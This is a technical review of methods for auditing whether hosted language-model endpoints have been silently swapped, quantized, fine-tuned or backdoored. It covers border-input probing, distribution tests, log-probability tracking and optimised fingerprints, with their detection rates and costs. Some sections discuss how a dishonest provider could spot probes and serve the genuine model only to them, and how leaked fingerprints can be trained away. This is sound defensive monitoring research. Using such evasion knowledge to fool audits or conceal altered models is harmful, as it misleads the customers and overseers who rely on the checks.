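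Together AI's changelog confirms one of the eight, the replacement of Mistral-7B with Ministral-3-14B. Two more involved DeepSeek-V3-0324 on Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected its own endpoint for that model to DeepSeek-V3.1 on 23 January 2026, and Chauvin and colleagues suggest that the other two providers may have done the same. The remaining five have no public explanation and could be model updates, hardware changes or false alarms. Nobody outside the companies can say how many changes the test missed.

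The threshold of 0.5 probably makes the count conservative. If a change only breaks an even tie between two tokens, the distance settles around the threshold. To stay clearly above it, an endpoint usually has to start giving tokens that it rarely or never gave before, as one would expect after a full replacement. The count may therefore have missed the kinds of subtle change that B3IT detected in the laboratory.

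Hourly monitoring with the same settings would have cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year. The reference stage cost less than half a cent per endpoint.

### Comparing longer answers

Model Equality Testing does not require a search for special prompts. Gao and colleagues asked a reference model and the endpoint to continue 25 short Wikipedia passages in five languages. They collected an average of ten continuations per passage from both the reference and the endpoint, each up to 50 tokens long, then tested whether the two sets of text could have come from the same source. The reference can be an official copy of the model or the same endpoint at an earlier date.

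Fifty-token answers are awkward to compare, because the same model at a temperature of 1 will almost never write the same continuation twice. The test therefore counts partial matches. It lines up two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same token:

$$k(y,y') = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y'_i\},$$

where $L$ is the maximum length and the symbol $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The distance between the reference $P$ and the endpoint $Q$ is then the maximum mean discrepancy,

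$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(P,P)] + \mathbb{E}[k(Q,Q)] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(P,Q)],$$

where each term is the average number of matches between two separate answers from the sources in brackets. Suppose two answers from the same source match at six positions on average, and two answers from different sources match at five. The distance is $6 + 6 - 10 = 2$. If the sources were identical, all three averages would be equal and the distance would be zero.

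Sampling makes the measured distance fluctuate around its true value, so the tester needs to know how large it could get by chance. The tester can estimate this with a permutation test, which involves pooling all the answers, then repeatedly splitting them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recalculating the distance. If fewer than 5% of the random splits produce a distance as large as the measured one, the tester concludes that the sources differ.

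Gao and colleagues had a median detection rate of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models, with a false alarm rate of 5%. (A watermark biases the choice of words so that someone can later recognize the text as machine-written.) This result isn't directly comparable to the ROC AUC of 0.61 on TinyChange, because the tests measured different things. Gao and colleagues tested larger changes than most of those in TinyChange, and they used 250 requests per test, with long answers. Their detection rate was much lower for the mildest change, a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit weights.

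In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues used this method to test 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. They accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights as genuine. Each audit cost less than $1, but repeating the more expensive ones every hour would cost thousands of dollars a year.

The choice of prompts can change the test's result. Fireworks' endpoint for Llama-3.1 8B passed with Wikipedia prompts but failed with programming problems and general instructions. Gao and colleagues suggest that these tasks may be more sensitive to changes such as quantization. They also allowed longer answers for these tasks, up to 250 tokens, which may have contributed to the failures.

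*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the test on "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. The test's results broadly agreed with those of a separate identification method, and both pointed to discrepancies in one provider's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5. According to the study, a pass does not certify that the service is honest, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample.

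### Ranking answers against a local copy

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that also works with longer answers, but the tester runs most of the sampling on their own computer. For each of 100 prompts, the tester requests one answer from the service and generates 100 answers locally. This requires an authentic copy of the model, so the test works only for models with public weights.

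The local copy then scores all 101 answers. At each position in an answer, it ranks every possible token from most to least probable and finds the rank of the token in the answer. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks. An answer in which every token ranks first scores 0, and an answer with ranks 1, 1 and 4 scores about 0.46.

If the service runs the authentic model, its answer is just another draw from the same source as the local ones. Its place among them should then be random, and over many prompts the places should spread evenly between 0 and 1. (The test breaks equal scores at random.) If the service runs a cruder model that picks improbable tokens more often, its answers will tend to come near the top of the ranking. The Cramér–von Mises test measures the departure from an even spread. With the $n$ places sorted from lowest to highest as $v_1, \dots, v_n$, its statistic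 is

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(v_i - \frac{i-0.5}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}.$$

Zhu and colleagues compared the method with Model Equality Testing, allowing each test 100 requests to the service. They simulated a provider that sent some share of the requests to a quantized substitute, varied that share from zero to 100%, and averaged the detection rate over the range. This average is different from ROC AUC. A test that could not detect the substitute would score about 0.05, its false alarm rate.

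| Substitute | Rank-based test | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |

The rank-based test was better for the 4-bit models, though only slightly for Llama. For the 8-bit versions of Mistral and Gemma, both methods did little better than chance. Hidden system prompts that encouraged the model to break its rules were much easier to detect, and the rank-based test scored at least 0.858 on all six combinations of model and prompt.

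One weakness of matching text by position is that a formatting difference can change the result. Hugging Face's service for Mistral-7B left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one place. Model Equality Testing flagged the endpoint in 100% of trials, but in only 21% after Zhu and colleagues restored the space. The rank-based test had flagged it in only 19% of trials before the space was restored. The missing space was a real difference in the output, though the model was probably the right one, so whether the 100% was a mistake depends on the purpose of the test.

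Zhu and colleagues also wanted a test that a dishonest provider couldn't easily recognize. They take their prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT and send each one only once. B3IT's probes would be much easier to spot, because few customers repeatedly send a single word fragment and ask for one token back. A dishonest provider could reserve the genuine model for such requests. But Zhu and colleagues haven't tested their method against a provider that knows how it works.

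The local copy can also reveal a substitution made before the first test. B3IT cannot, because it compares an endpoint's answers only with its own earlier answers. If the provider was already running a quantized model when the tester collected the reference answers, B3IT would use that model as the baseline.

### What log-probabilities add

If a service returns log-probabilities, a tester doesn't need to search for ties or collect long answers. Chauvin and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" and requested one token of output, along with the log-probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. They repeated this ten times at each stage. If a token was missing from one of the lists, they gave it the lowest log-probability on that list.

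The score is the average difference between the two stages. Writing $\bar a_i$ and $\bar b_i$ for the mean log-probability of token $i$ at the reference and detection stages, and $m$ for the number of tokens on any of the lists, it is

$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} |\bar a_i - \bar b_i|.$$

A permutation test then determines whether $S$ is larger than expected by chance. The method doesn't depend on a tie because it uses the probabilities directly. If a change moved the probability of the top token from 62% to 63%, a tester who saw only text would need thousands of answers to notice. A tester with log-probabilities would see the value rise from about −0.478 to −0.462 in every answer, and would only need to check that the rise exceeds the server's usual fluctuation.

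Chauvin and colleagues found that the choice of prompt made little difference. They tried 16 prompts with average lengths from 1.5 to 33 tokens, and the longest improved the ROC AUC by only about 0.01 over the shortest. An arbitrary letter is therefore an adequate token probe if the service returns log-probabilities. Most of the work in B3IT goes into recovering some of that information from plain text.

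B3IT is nearly as accurate as log-probability tracking on the nine-model version of TinyChange. The published costs, $0.14 a year for log-probability tracking and $2.2 for B3IT, are not directly comparable because the first corresponds to one request an hour, so each new set of ten samples takes ten hours to collect. Collecting all ten every hour would cost about $1.40 a year, a little less than B3IT.

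Chauvin and colleagues used log-probabilities to monitor 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. They asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

This comes to 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. B3IT found eight changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year. The nearly threefold difference is not a measure of relative sensitivity, because the studies covered different endpoints in different months and used different rules for counting a change. Both studies suggest that changes are common on endpoints of this kind.

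### One prompt set for every endpoint

B3IT needs a new search for every endpoint, but a single set of prompts can also be used for all of them. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this, called Stability Monitor. It sends each prompt several times, for a total of 800 requests, and converts the first token of every answer into a vector using its own table. The method uses token probes, since the prompts are ordinary text and the vectors describe the model's output.

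For each prompt, the system calculates the energy distance between the old vectors $X$ and the new vectors $Y$:

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X - Y\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert X - X'\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert Y - Y'\rVert,$$

where $X'$ and $Y'$ are further draws from the same sources. This has the same structure as the distance in Model Equality Testing, except that it uses differences between answers where the other uses matches. The system adds up the distances for all prompts and applies a permutation test. It also accumulates evidence from one round to the next, so a change too small to stand out in a single round can still trigger an alarm eventually.

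Leshin and colleagues tested the system on models they hosted themselves. It detected a different model family, a newer version, different serving software and a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit weights, each in the first round after the change. The system needed 18 rounds, or 14,400 requests, to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. There were no false alarms. The experiment was small, though, and didn't include changes as slight as a single step of fine-tuning.

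One alarm on a commercial endpoint has a confirmed cause. Stability Monitor flagged a change at the provider Parasail in December 2025, and Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

The main disadvantage of a general prompt set is that it needs more requests to detect a small change, because most of its prompts will not be close to a tie on any given model.

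| Method | Prompts | New requests per test | What the tester reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | One arbitrary letter | 10 | Log-probabilities of one token |
| B3IT | Five border inputs for that endpoint | 15 | First token |
| Rank-based uniformity test | 100 ordinary requests | 100, plus 10,000 local answers | Up to 30 tokens |
| Model Equality Testing | 25 Wikipedia passages | 250 | Up to 50 tokens |
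| Stability Monitor | One fixed set for all endpoints | 800 | First token |

Another method uses a benchmark as the fixed prompt set and compares the share of correct answers. Chauvin and colleagues tried this in 2025 with 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. The method had a ROC AUC of 0.878 on the original TinyChange, against 0.670 for Model Equality Testing, but cost $332 a year. They also cite DailyBench, which ran a larger benchmark on five models four times a day and closed after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

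Skipping the search for border inputs saves few requests. Chauvin and colleagues needed fewer than 1,500 requests to find such inputs on most endpoints, which is fewer than Stability Monitor uses in two rounds. However, a fixed set of prompts works on endpoints where a search finds no ties, and it allows direct comparisons between providers. Leshin and colleagues measured how far each provider's answers for a given model were from the other providers' combined answers. Border inputs are unsuitable for this because a prompt that is tied at one provider often isn't tied at another.

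A fixed set also remains useful after a change. Suppose a provider replaces model A with model B, and later fine-tunes B slightly. Border inputs for A would probably reveal the replacement, but most of them would have a clear top token on B, so they would detect the fine-tuning poorly. The tester would have to search for new border inputs after every alarm, which could be a serious nuisance on an unstable endpoint. When Leshin and colleagues monitored Kimi-K2-0905 in November 2025, almost every round on DeepInfra's endpoint triggered an alarm, while the endpoint of Moonshot, the model's developer, triggered none.

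## How are probes optimised in embedding space?

B3IT finds sensitive inputs by trying many prompts. A tester who has the model's weights can instead calculate how to adjust an input so that the output depends more strongly on those weights, and repeat this in hundreds of small steps. This only works if the input can change by small amounts. Words can't, so the technique began with image classifiers, where pixel values can be adjusted slightly.

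### Sensitive samples for image classifiers

*Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2019) considers a customer who uploads an image classifier to a cloud service and worries that someone will alter it there. The customer keeps a copy of the original and uses white-box access to it to make test images. Testing the uploaded model only requires sending it the images and reading the labels.

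1. The customer starts from an ordinary photograph $v_0$.
2. Using the local copy, the customer calculates how strongly the outputs depend on the weights, and which change to each pixel would increase this dependence.
3. The customer shifts every pixel slightly in that direction, keeping its value between 0 and 255.
4. The customer repeats steps 2 and 3 until the image differs from $v_0$ by a fixed limit or 1,000 rounds have passed, then stores the image with the original model's label.

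The search maximises the same gradient norm that ESF later adopted, but calculates it only for the last layer's weights. The limit on the change, $\epsilon$, keeps each image looking like a photograph, so a dishonest provider can't easily pick out the test images.

A single image can miss changes to some of a model's weights. If a neuron outputs zero for that image, changing the weights on its outgoing connections doesn't affect the model's output. *VerIDeep* (2018), an extended version of the paper, derives this from the gradient. He and colleagues therefore generate 500 images and choose a few that together activate as many neurons as possible, adding at each step the image that activates the most neurons not yet covered.

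The customer raises an alarm if any label differs from the stored one. He et al. tested this check on a face recognition model that misidentified anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses, two traffic-sign models that misread stop signs, and a compressed image classifier. The table shows how often the check missed each alteration.

| Alteration | 1 image | 3 images | 8 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden trigger (glasses) | 5.93% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
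| Stop sign read as any other sign | 12.26% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| Stop sign read as "Speed 100km" | 2.20% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Compression | 48.93% | 4.72% | 0.04% |

These percentages come from 10,000 random selections of test images, apparently on one altered model of each kind, so they don't show how much the results would vary between altered models. The comparison with unoptimised images is more informative. For the first stop-sign model, it took two optimised images or 125 ordinary photographs to bring the miss rate below 0.1%. Detection also improved when the service returned the top label's probability to two decimal places, with a miss rate of only 0.43% for the hidden trigger using a single image.

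One weakness of the search is that it ignores how close the image is to changing its label. Suppose the top label leads the next by $\ell$, and the gradient of that lead with respect to the weights has length $G$. The smallest change to the weights that flips the label is then roughly $\ell/G$. An image with $\ell = 0.1$ and $G = 1$ changes label after a weight change of about 0.1, while one with $\ell = 5$ and $G = 10$ needs about 0.5, even though its gradient is ten times larger. *SDBF* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by placing images near steep decision boundaries, where the lead is small and the gradient large. It reports that earlier methods based on boundaries clearly outperformed those based on gradients alone. B3IT's border inputs apply the same idea to language models, with a lead of about zero.

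### Discrete inputs and random outputs

This was easy for images because the service received the optimised pixels almost unchanged and always gave the same image the same label. Because the labels were consistent, He and colleagues had no false alarms.

Tokens are discrete, so a search in small steps has to adjust the input embeddings. The resulting vectors almost never match the embedding of any token. Researchers call a block of such vectors a soft prompt. *Prefix-Tuning* optimises these vectors for a task, but the same procedure can maximise sensitivity to model changes. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that soft prompts occupy different regions of embedding space from ordinary prompts.

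Hu and colleagues adapted the image method to Qwen2.5-0.5B by treating the first output token as the label. One fingerprint had a detection rate of only 15.4% on copies with all weights fine-tuned on poisoned data, compared with 23.7% for ordinary prompts with RESF's own statistical test. The adapted method also flagged unchanged models too often, because random sampling changed the first token.

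### ESF: a stored set of 50 tokens

ESF handles randomness by storing all the answers that an unchanged model might plausibly give.

1. The owner takes a piece of source text at random and adjusts its representation $x$ by gradient ascent, $x_{i+1} = x_i + \eta\,\nabla S(x_i)$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $S$ is the length of the last hidden state, ESF's shortcut for sensitivity.
2. The owner makes 2,500 such inputs and keeps the 500 most sensitive.
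3. For each one, the owner records the 50 tokens that the original model ranks as most likely to come first in its answer.
4. The tester sends the fingerprint, splits the returned text into tokens and checks the first. If it isn't among the 50, the tester flags the model as changed. With several fingerprints, one unexpected token is enough.

The number 50 comes from a common serving setting called top-K sampling, which restricts sampling to the model's $K$ most likely tokens. If the service sets $K$ to 50 or less and its calculations match the owner's, an unchanged model can only output tokens in the stored set, at any temperature.

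This tolerance also hides many changes. A token already in the set could go from a probability of 1% to 90% without triggering an alarm. A change is detectable only if it gives substantial probability to tokens that previously ranked 51st or lower. Each fingerprint supplies only one random answer, so the detection rate is the average probability that altered models assign to such tokens.

Bai and colleagues report high detection rates by that standard. For LLaMA-3-8B, a single fingerprint detected fine-tuning of all the weights 100% of the time, so training must have moved practically all the probability outside the original 50 tokens. Light fine-tuning seems unlikely to change the response to an ordinary question this much, which suggests that the search finds inputs for which the model has no stable response.

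To choose several fingerprints, ESF picks the first at random, then repeatedly adds the candidate that is farthest from its nearest already chosen fingerprint, measuring distance between last hidden states. If four candidates lay on a line at 0, 1, 4 and 10 and the first choice was 1, ESF would choose 10 next, then 4.

Spreading the fingerprints out should help because fingerprints whose last hidden states point the same way miss the same changes. If someone changes the last layer's weights by $\Delta W$, the logits move by $\Delta W\,r$, where $r$ is the last hidden state. A fingerprint cannot detect the change if $\Delta W\,r = 0$, which then also holds for any other hidden state in the same direction. Bai and colleagues give a more elaborate proof, but it contains an error. It starts from a bound showing that unusually long hidden states are rare and wrongly concludes that a set of fingerprints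 will almost certainly contain one.

The experiment is more convincing. On copies of Qwen-2.5-0.5B with a backdoor in the last three layers, one fingerprint had a detection rate of 47.6%. If two fingerprints missed independently, a pair would detect 72.5%. Pairs chosen at random reached only 61.6%, presumably because both fingerprints tended to miss the same copies. Pairs chosen to be far apart reached 88.2%, so the second fingerprint detected about 77% of the cases that the first missed. Part of the gain may come from choosing more sensitive fingerprints rather than more varied ones, since the rule favours long hidden states, which tend to lie far from the others.

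### RESF: a soft prompt and two checks

RESF begins with 20 random tokens and replaces them with their input embeddings, which form a soft prompt. Over 500 steps, the search adjusts these vectors to make the entropy of the next-token distribution highly sensitive to changes in the weights while keeping that entropy low. Another 200 steps turn the vectors back into tokens. The owner makes 100 fingerprints for each model.

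For each fingerprint, the owner records the tokens with a probability above 1% at a temperature of 0.7. The tester then sends the fingerprint up to 100 times and applies two checks as the answers arrive.

The first check looks for unexpected tokens, as in ESF, but allows for the small probability $p_{\text{out}}$ that an unchanged model gives a token outside the recorded list. The chance of at least one such token in $t$ answers is $1-(1-p_{\text{out}})^t$. An unexpected token therefore triggers an alarm only if it appears within the first

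$$N_E = \left\lceil \frac{\log(1-\alpha_E)}{\log(1-p_{\text{out}})} \right\rceil$$

answers, where $\alpha_E$ is the false alarm rate the tester accepts. Hu and colleagues set it to 1%. If $p_{\text{out}}$ is 0.1%, the window is 11 answers. The formula rounds up, so the window always includes at least the first answer. If $p_{\text{out}}$ were 5%, this check would raise a false alarm 5% of the time on that answer alone, five times the accepted rate. The guarantee therefore depends on fingerprints with very little probability outside the list, which the penalty on entropy encourages.

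The second check compares the whole distribution of answers with what a different temperature could produce. Changing the temperature from $T_0$ to $T$ raises every probability to the power $\beta = T_0/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1:

$$q_i(\beta) = \frac{p_i^{\beta}}{\sum_j p_j^{\beta}}.$$

Suppose the original model answers "Yes" 60% of the time, "Sure" 30% and "No" 10%. Halving the temperature to 0.35 gives $\beta = 2$ and probabilities of about 78%, 20% and 2%. If 100 new answers divide in roughly those proportions, the tester attributes the difference to temperature. But if there are 60 "Yes", 10 "Sure" and 30 "No" answers, no lower temperature fits, because lowering the temperature can't make "No" more likely than "Sure".

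To make this decision, the tester estimates the best-fitting $\beta$ (restricted to 1 or more, so it only allows for lower temperatures) and calculates Pearson's statistic,

$$\chi^2 = \sum_i \frac{(n_i - e_i)^2}{e_i},$$

from the observed counts $n_i$ and the expected counts $e_i$. In the example with 60, 10 and 30, the best fit is $\beta = 1$ and the statistic is about 53. The threshold for three recorded tokens is about 14.5, so the tester raises an alarm. The threshold is stricter than in a single test because the tester repeats the calculation after every answer from the 30th to the 100th. Each of these 71 looks gets 1/71 of the total false alarm rate of 5%.

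When only two tokens have any real probability, this check can mistake a change in the model for a change in temperature. If the recorded split is 82–18 and the altered model gives 90–10, a temperature of about 0.48 would produce the same new split. An exact tie stays 50–50 at every temperature, so a move to 90–10 can only mean that something else changed. Ties would therefore suit this check well, although RESF's search avoids them.

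Hu and colleagues also found that lowering the temperature to 0.3 or 0.1 reduced RESF's detection rates, although five fingerprints still detected at least 84.7% of poisoned models at 0.1. The signal-to-noise ratio predicts this reduction for inputs with one clear top token.

### Detection rates by type of change

ESF and RESF went through similar experiments, on versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, LLaMA with 1 and 8 billion, and Mistral with 7 billion. In both studies the altered copies included:

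- models fine-tuned once through 5,000 instruction-following examples,
- models with a backdoor, for which 500 of the 5,000 examples contained a trigger that forced a wrong answer,
- models compressed to 8-bit or 4-bit weights.

The training updated either all the weights, only the last three layers, or a LoRA add-on. The table gives the detection rate with one fingerprint, averaged over the five models, with the lowest and highest rates in brackets. The averages were calculated from the published results.

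| Change | ESF | RESF |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, all weights | 92.6% (72.0–100) | 80.8% (75.3–87.7) |
| Fine-tuning, last three layers | 69.7% (45.6–95.2) | 65.2% (50.4–73.4) |
| Fine-tuning, LoRA | 67.1% (56.2–80.0) | 42.1% (32.0–64.1) |
| Backdoor, all weights | 93.2% (76.4–100) | 82.9% (75.8–89.4) |
| Backdoor, last three layers | 71.3% (47.6–95.8) | 67.5% (58.6–73.8) |
| Backdoor, LoRA | 74.1% (62.8–86.6) | 42.0% (34.9–55.0) |
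| 4-bit compression | 70.4% (55.6–81.2) | 75.8% (62.1–86.4) |
| 8-bit compression | 55.2% (43.4–66.2) | 60.0% (37.9–82.3) |

With five fingerprints, ESF detected at least 99.2% of every type of change on every model, and RESF at least 96.4%.

LoRA was the hardest change to detect with a single RESF fingerprint, and it was also the hardest kind of fine-tuning to detect in TinyChange. For ESF, the hardest change was 8-bit compression. ESF's experiments used the same learning rate for LoRA as for full fine-tuning, although LoRA usually needs a higher one, so the LoRA copies may have changed very little. The order of the middle rows is less certain for ESF because an appendix swaps the labels of LoRA and last-three-layer training for the backdoored copies of the smallest Qwen model, though the rest of the paper supports the order given here.

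"One fingerprint" is one request in the ESF column but up to 100 requests with the same input in the RESF column. ESF therefore achieved its higher averages for fine-tuning and backdoors with much less data. RESF's averages may be lower because it favours inputs with a dominant answer, and a slight LoRA update can easily leave that answer dominant. The two papers share five authors, but Hu and colleagues don't compare RESF with ESF, so no experiment has tested both on the same altered copies.

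RESF's results with five fingerprints are hard to reconcile with its results with one. Hu and colleagues say they chose fingerprints at random, but not how they combined the results of five. On Mistral, one fingerprint detected LoRA fine-tuning 32.0% of the time. If an alarm from any of five random fingerprints counted as a detection, the combined rate would be about 86%, but they report 97.8%. RESF's false alarm rate also falls as fingerprints are added, which couldn't happen under that rule. ESF's figures don't have this problem, since ESF selects fingerprints that complement each other.

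The single-fingerprint results are still good evidence that optimisation works. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, RESF's fingerprints detected 89.4% of copies backdoored through full training, 62.1% of those backdoored by training the last three layers, and 42.3% of those backdoored with LoRA. Unoptimised prompts detected 23.7%, 15.3% and 14.2% in the same test. After only ten training steps on poisoned data, one RESF fingerprint detected 37.7% of the altered copies.

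RESF can also improve detection by reading more of each answer. To extend a fingerprint, it adds the model's most likely first token to the input, then optimises for the token that follows. Reading three tokens instead of one raised the detection rate for LoRA backdoors on the smallest Qwen model from 42.3% to 68.9%.

Both groups also tested replacing the whole model. A single ESF fingerprint made for Qwen-2.5-0.5B detected replacement by the 7-billion-parameter version 66.6% of the time, compared with 95.2% for fine-tuned copies of the small model. Models from the same family probably share many likely first tokens, and ESF does not detect any change within its stored set. When the replacement came from a different family, most of ESF's single-fingerprint detection rates were 99.8% or 100%.

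### Hiding the probes, and what happens if they leak

ESF and RESF initially drop the limit $\epsilon$ that made the image probes look natural, so their text is conspicuous. This shows in its perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns a text a lower probability. On Qwen-2.5-0.5B, ordinary 20-token passages had a perplexity of about 20, while ESF's fingerprints averaged 5.6 million and RESF's about 5,700. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) found that optimised prompts consist largely of rare tokens, and that a simple classifier can also recognise them from a model's internal activations. A dishonest provider could therefore recognise these probes, as it could recognise B3IT's.

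Bai and colleagues tried rewarding similarity to the original text. Perplexity fell to 66, but the detection rate also fell, to 27.6% with one fingerprint (below every single-fingerprint rate in their main experiments) and 93.4% with five. In the formula they print, the similarity term adds at most 0.05 to a score that ranged from roughly 1,800 to 2,500 during a search on Qwen-2.5-0.5B. That is too little to guide the search, so they presumably scaled the two terms differently in practice.

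A different approach is to hide the optimised tokens among ordinary ones. Hu and colleagues split each RESF fingerprint into four pieces, spread them through 100 tokens of natural text and optimised the pieces together, which lowered the perplexity to 32. They describe the wrapped fingerprints as robust but give no detection rates. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (2026), a later critique, found that attempts to conceal fingerprints reduced either sensitivity or success in generating them.

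Detection also depends on keeping the fingerprints secret. He et al. considered an attacker who creates new sensitive images and trains the altered classifier to label them correctly. The extra training moved the model even further from the original, so the miss rate for the first stop-sign model fell from 12.3% to 4.8%. Bai et al. instead leaked half of ESF's actual fingerprints to a simulated attacker, whose training eventually reduced the detection rate of a single leaked fingerprint to zero. The unleaked half remained almost as effective as before.

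### Why these are converted probes

ESF and RESF both construct probes with white-box access but detect changes using only text, so the detection rates in the table are for probes converted to text. The table doesn't show what the optimised vectors could have detected if a service had accepted them.

RESF explains how it converts optimised embeddings to tokens, but ESF does not. ESF describes adding a continuous perturbation to the input and later sending text, but neither the main paper nor its appendix covers the step in between. Bai and colleagues don't appear to have released code that would settle it. They must have converted the input somehow, since they report perplexities, which require tokens. Neither paper gives a detection rate before conversion, so we can't tell from them how much the conversion reduces sensitivity.

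No published study seems to have compared two versions of a language model by sending optimised or perturbed embeddings directly to both. Someone who runs the server faces no technical obstacle to doing this. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) served soft prompts for a vision-language model with vLLM, a widely used serving program, by adding the vectors to the model's input table as new tokens.

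The closest experiment, *DriftScope* (2026), is on image generators. It takes a diffusion model before and after fine-tuning, freezes both versions, and optimises a soft prompt to make them process the same input as differently as possible. It then ranks words by how much the associated images have changed. Because the optimisation uses both versions, it can target the actual change, whereas ESF and RESF have to cover any possible change. But someone who has both sets of weights already knows that they differ, so DriftScope is more useful for finding out what a change affected than for monitoring a hosted model.

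*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) perturbs a language model's input embeddings directly, though its purpose is to identify false answers. It argues that a small shift in the input is locally equivalent to a small change in the weights. In a single layer that multiplies its input $x$ by $W$, changing the weights by $\Delta W$ adds $\Delta W\,x$ to the output, and shifting the input by $\delta$ adds $W\delta$. If some $\delta$ makes these equal, the later layers receive the same numbers in both cases. In a whole language model, the same weights act on every token, so a single shift may not reproduce all the effects of changing them.

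In support, the paper reports that adding noise to the embeddings identified false answers about as well as dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network. It calls this a proof of the equivalence, but similar accuracy on one task is much weaker evidence than a proof. If the equivalence holds, an owner could estimate a prompt's sensitivity by adding noise to its embeddings and measuring how much the output changes, without calculating gradients with respect to the weights.

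## How large is each search space, and what does a search cost?

Qwen2.5-7B, which appears in the experiments on B3IT, ESF and RESF, has an input table of about 152,000 rows with 3,584 numbers in each. A tester using tokens can choose from about 152,000 one-token prompts, 23 billion two-token prompts or $8 \times 10^{25}$ five-token prompts. An embedding probe of one position has 3,584 numbers to set, and a probe of five positions has 17,920. In principle these numbers vary continuously, so there are infinitely many probes. In practice, a number stored in bfloat16 has at most 65,536 possible values, which allows up to $65{,}536^{3584}$, or about $10^{17262}$, different vectors at a single position.

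These totals are a poor guide to how many inputs a tester must try. A tester who picks inputs at random needs about $1/f$ of them to find a good one, where $f$ is the share of inputs that are good. For example, it takes about four draws to find a heart, whether the cards come from one pack or a million packs shuffled together.

The effort a search takes also depends on whether the tester has a gradient. A gradient shows how to improve the input after each attempt, so the tester can reach inputs far too rare to find by chance. Without it, a failed attempt gives little indication of what to try next.

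### Requests per border input

For tokens, Chauvin and colleagues measured $f$ directly in laboratory experiments. They sent 20,000 very short prompts to each of nine models, three times each, and mixed in simulated traffic so that the arithmetic varied as it would on a busy server. They found between 105 and 1,182 border inputs per model. Each model received 60,000 requests, so finding one border input took between 51 and 571 requests. At the GPT-4.1 prices behind B3IT's yearly cost of $2.2, finding each one would cost less than a cent.

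The general formula is short. Suppose a share $f$ of the candidates are even two-way ties, and the tester stops sampling a candidate as soon as two answers differ. A candidate without a tie always uses three requests. A tied one uses 2.5 on average, because the second answer differs from the first half the time, and the tester recognises it with probability 3/4. The expected number of requests per border input is therefore

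$$\frac{3(1-f) + 2.5f}{0.75f} = \frac{4}{f} - \frac{2}{3}.$$

That gives about 79 requests if 5% of the candidates are tied and 399 if 1% are. The number of possible prompts isn't in the formula and would matter only if the tester ran out of candidates, which is unlikely. B3IT needs five border inputs, and at the rates from the laboratory, a search through all 152,000 one-token prompts would find roughly 800 to 9,000.

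Commercial endpoints vary more widely. OpenAI's two endpoints for GPT-4o mini yielded 33 border inputs from 2,997 requests and 32 from 3,000, or one per 90 to 95 requests. At the other extreme, one endpoint yielded 119 from 447 requests. At three requests per candidate, that means about 80% of the candidates gave more than one answer. If every candidate had been an even tie between two tokens, three requests would have revealed only 75% of them. Either ties among several tokens were common there, or the service added randomness despite a temperature of zero.

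A search that needs very few queries can therefore be a bad sign. If a service samples at a higher temperature than the tester requested, many prompts will give varied answers without being close to a tie, and they will be less sensitive to small changes. When Chauvin and colleagues raised the temperature, they found border inputs on more endpoints, but the inputs were less selective.

### Searching with the model's gradients

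An owner with the weights can use backpropagation, the standard method for calculating gradients, to get the slopes for all 3,584 numbers in one backward pass through the model. This typically takes a few times as long as running the model once, so the embedding space's high dimension is not much of an obstacle.

Bai and colleagues measured how long it takes to generate one ESF fingerprint on two Nvidia H20 processors. They compared ESF's shortcut, which lengthens the last hidden state, with optimising the gradient over all the layers.

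| Model | ESF's shortcut | Full gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 24 seconds | 84 seconds |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 50 seconds | 207 seconds |
| Mistral-7B | 103 seconds | 322 seconds |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 147 seconds | 509 seconds |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 299 seconds | 1,017 seconds |

The shortcut also used less memory, for example 66 GB instead of 105 GB for LLaMA-3-8B. It is somewhat less sensitive, but on the smallest Qwen model the saving seems worthwhile. Two well-spaced ESF fingerprints take 48 seconds to generate, compared with 84 seconds for one full-gradient fingerprint, and they detected more of the copies with a backdoor in the last three layers. This comparison is somewhat favorable to ESF, because well-spaced fingerprints have to be chosen from a larger pool.

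Building that pool is the slowest part of the search. At the speeds in the table, generating ESF's 2,500 candidates one at a time would take about 17 hours for Qwen-2.5-0.5B and almost nine days for LLaMA-3-8B. An owner who needs only a few fingerprints could presumably use a much smaller pool, though the published detection rates come from the full one.

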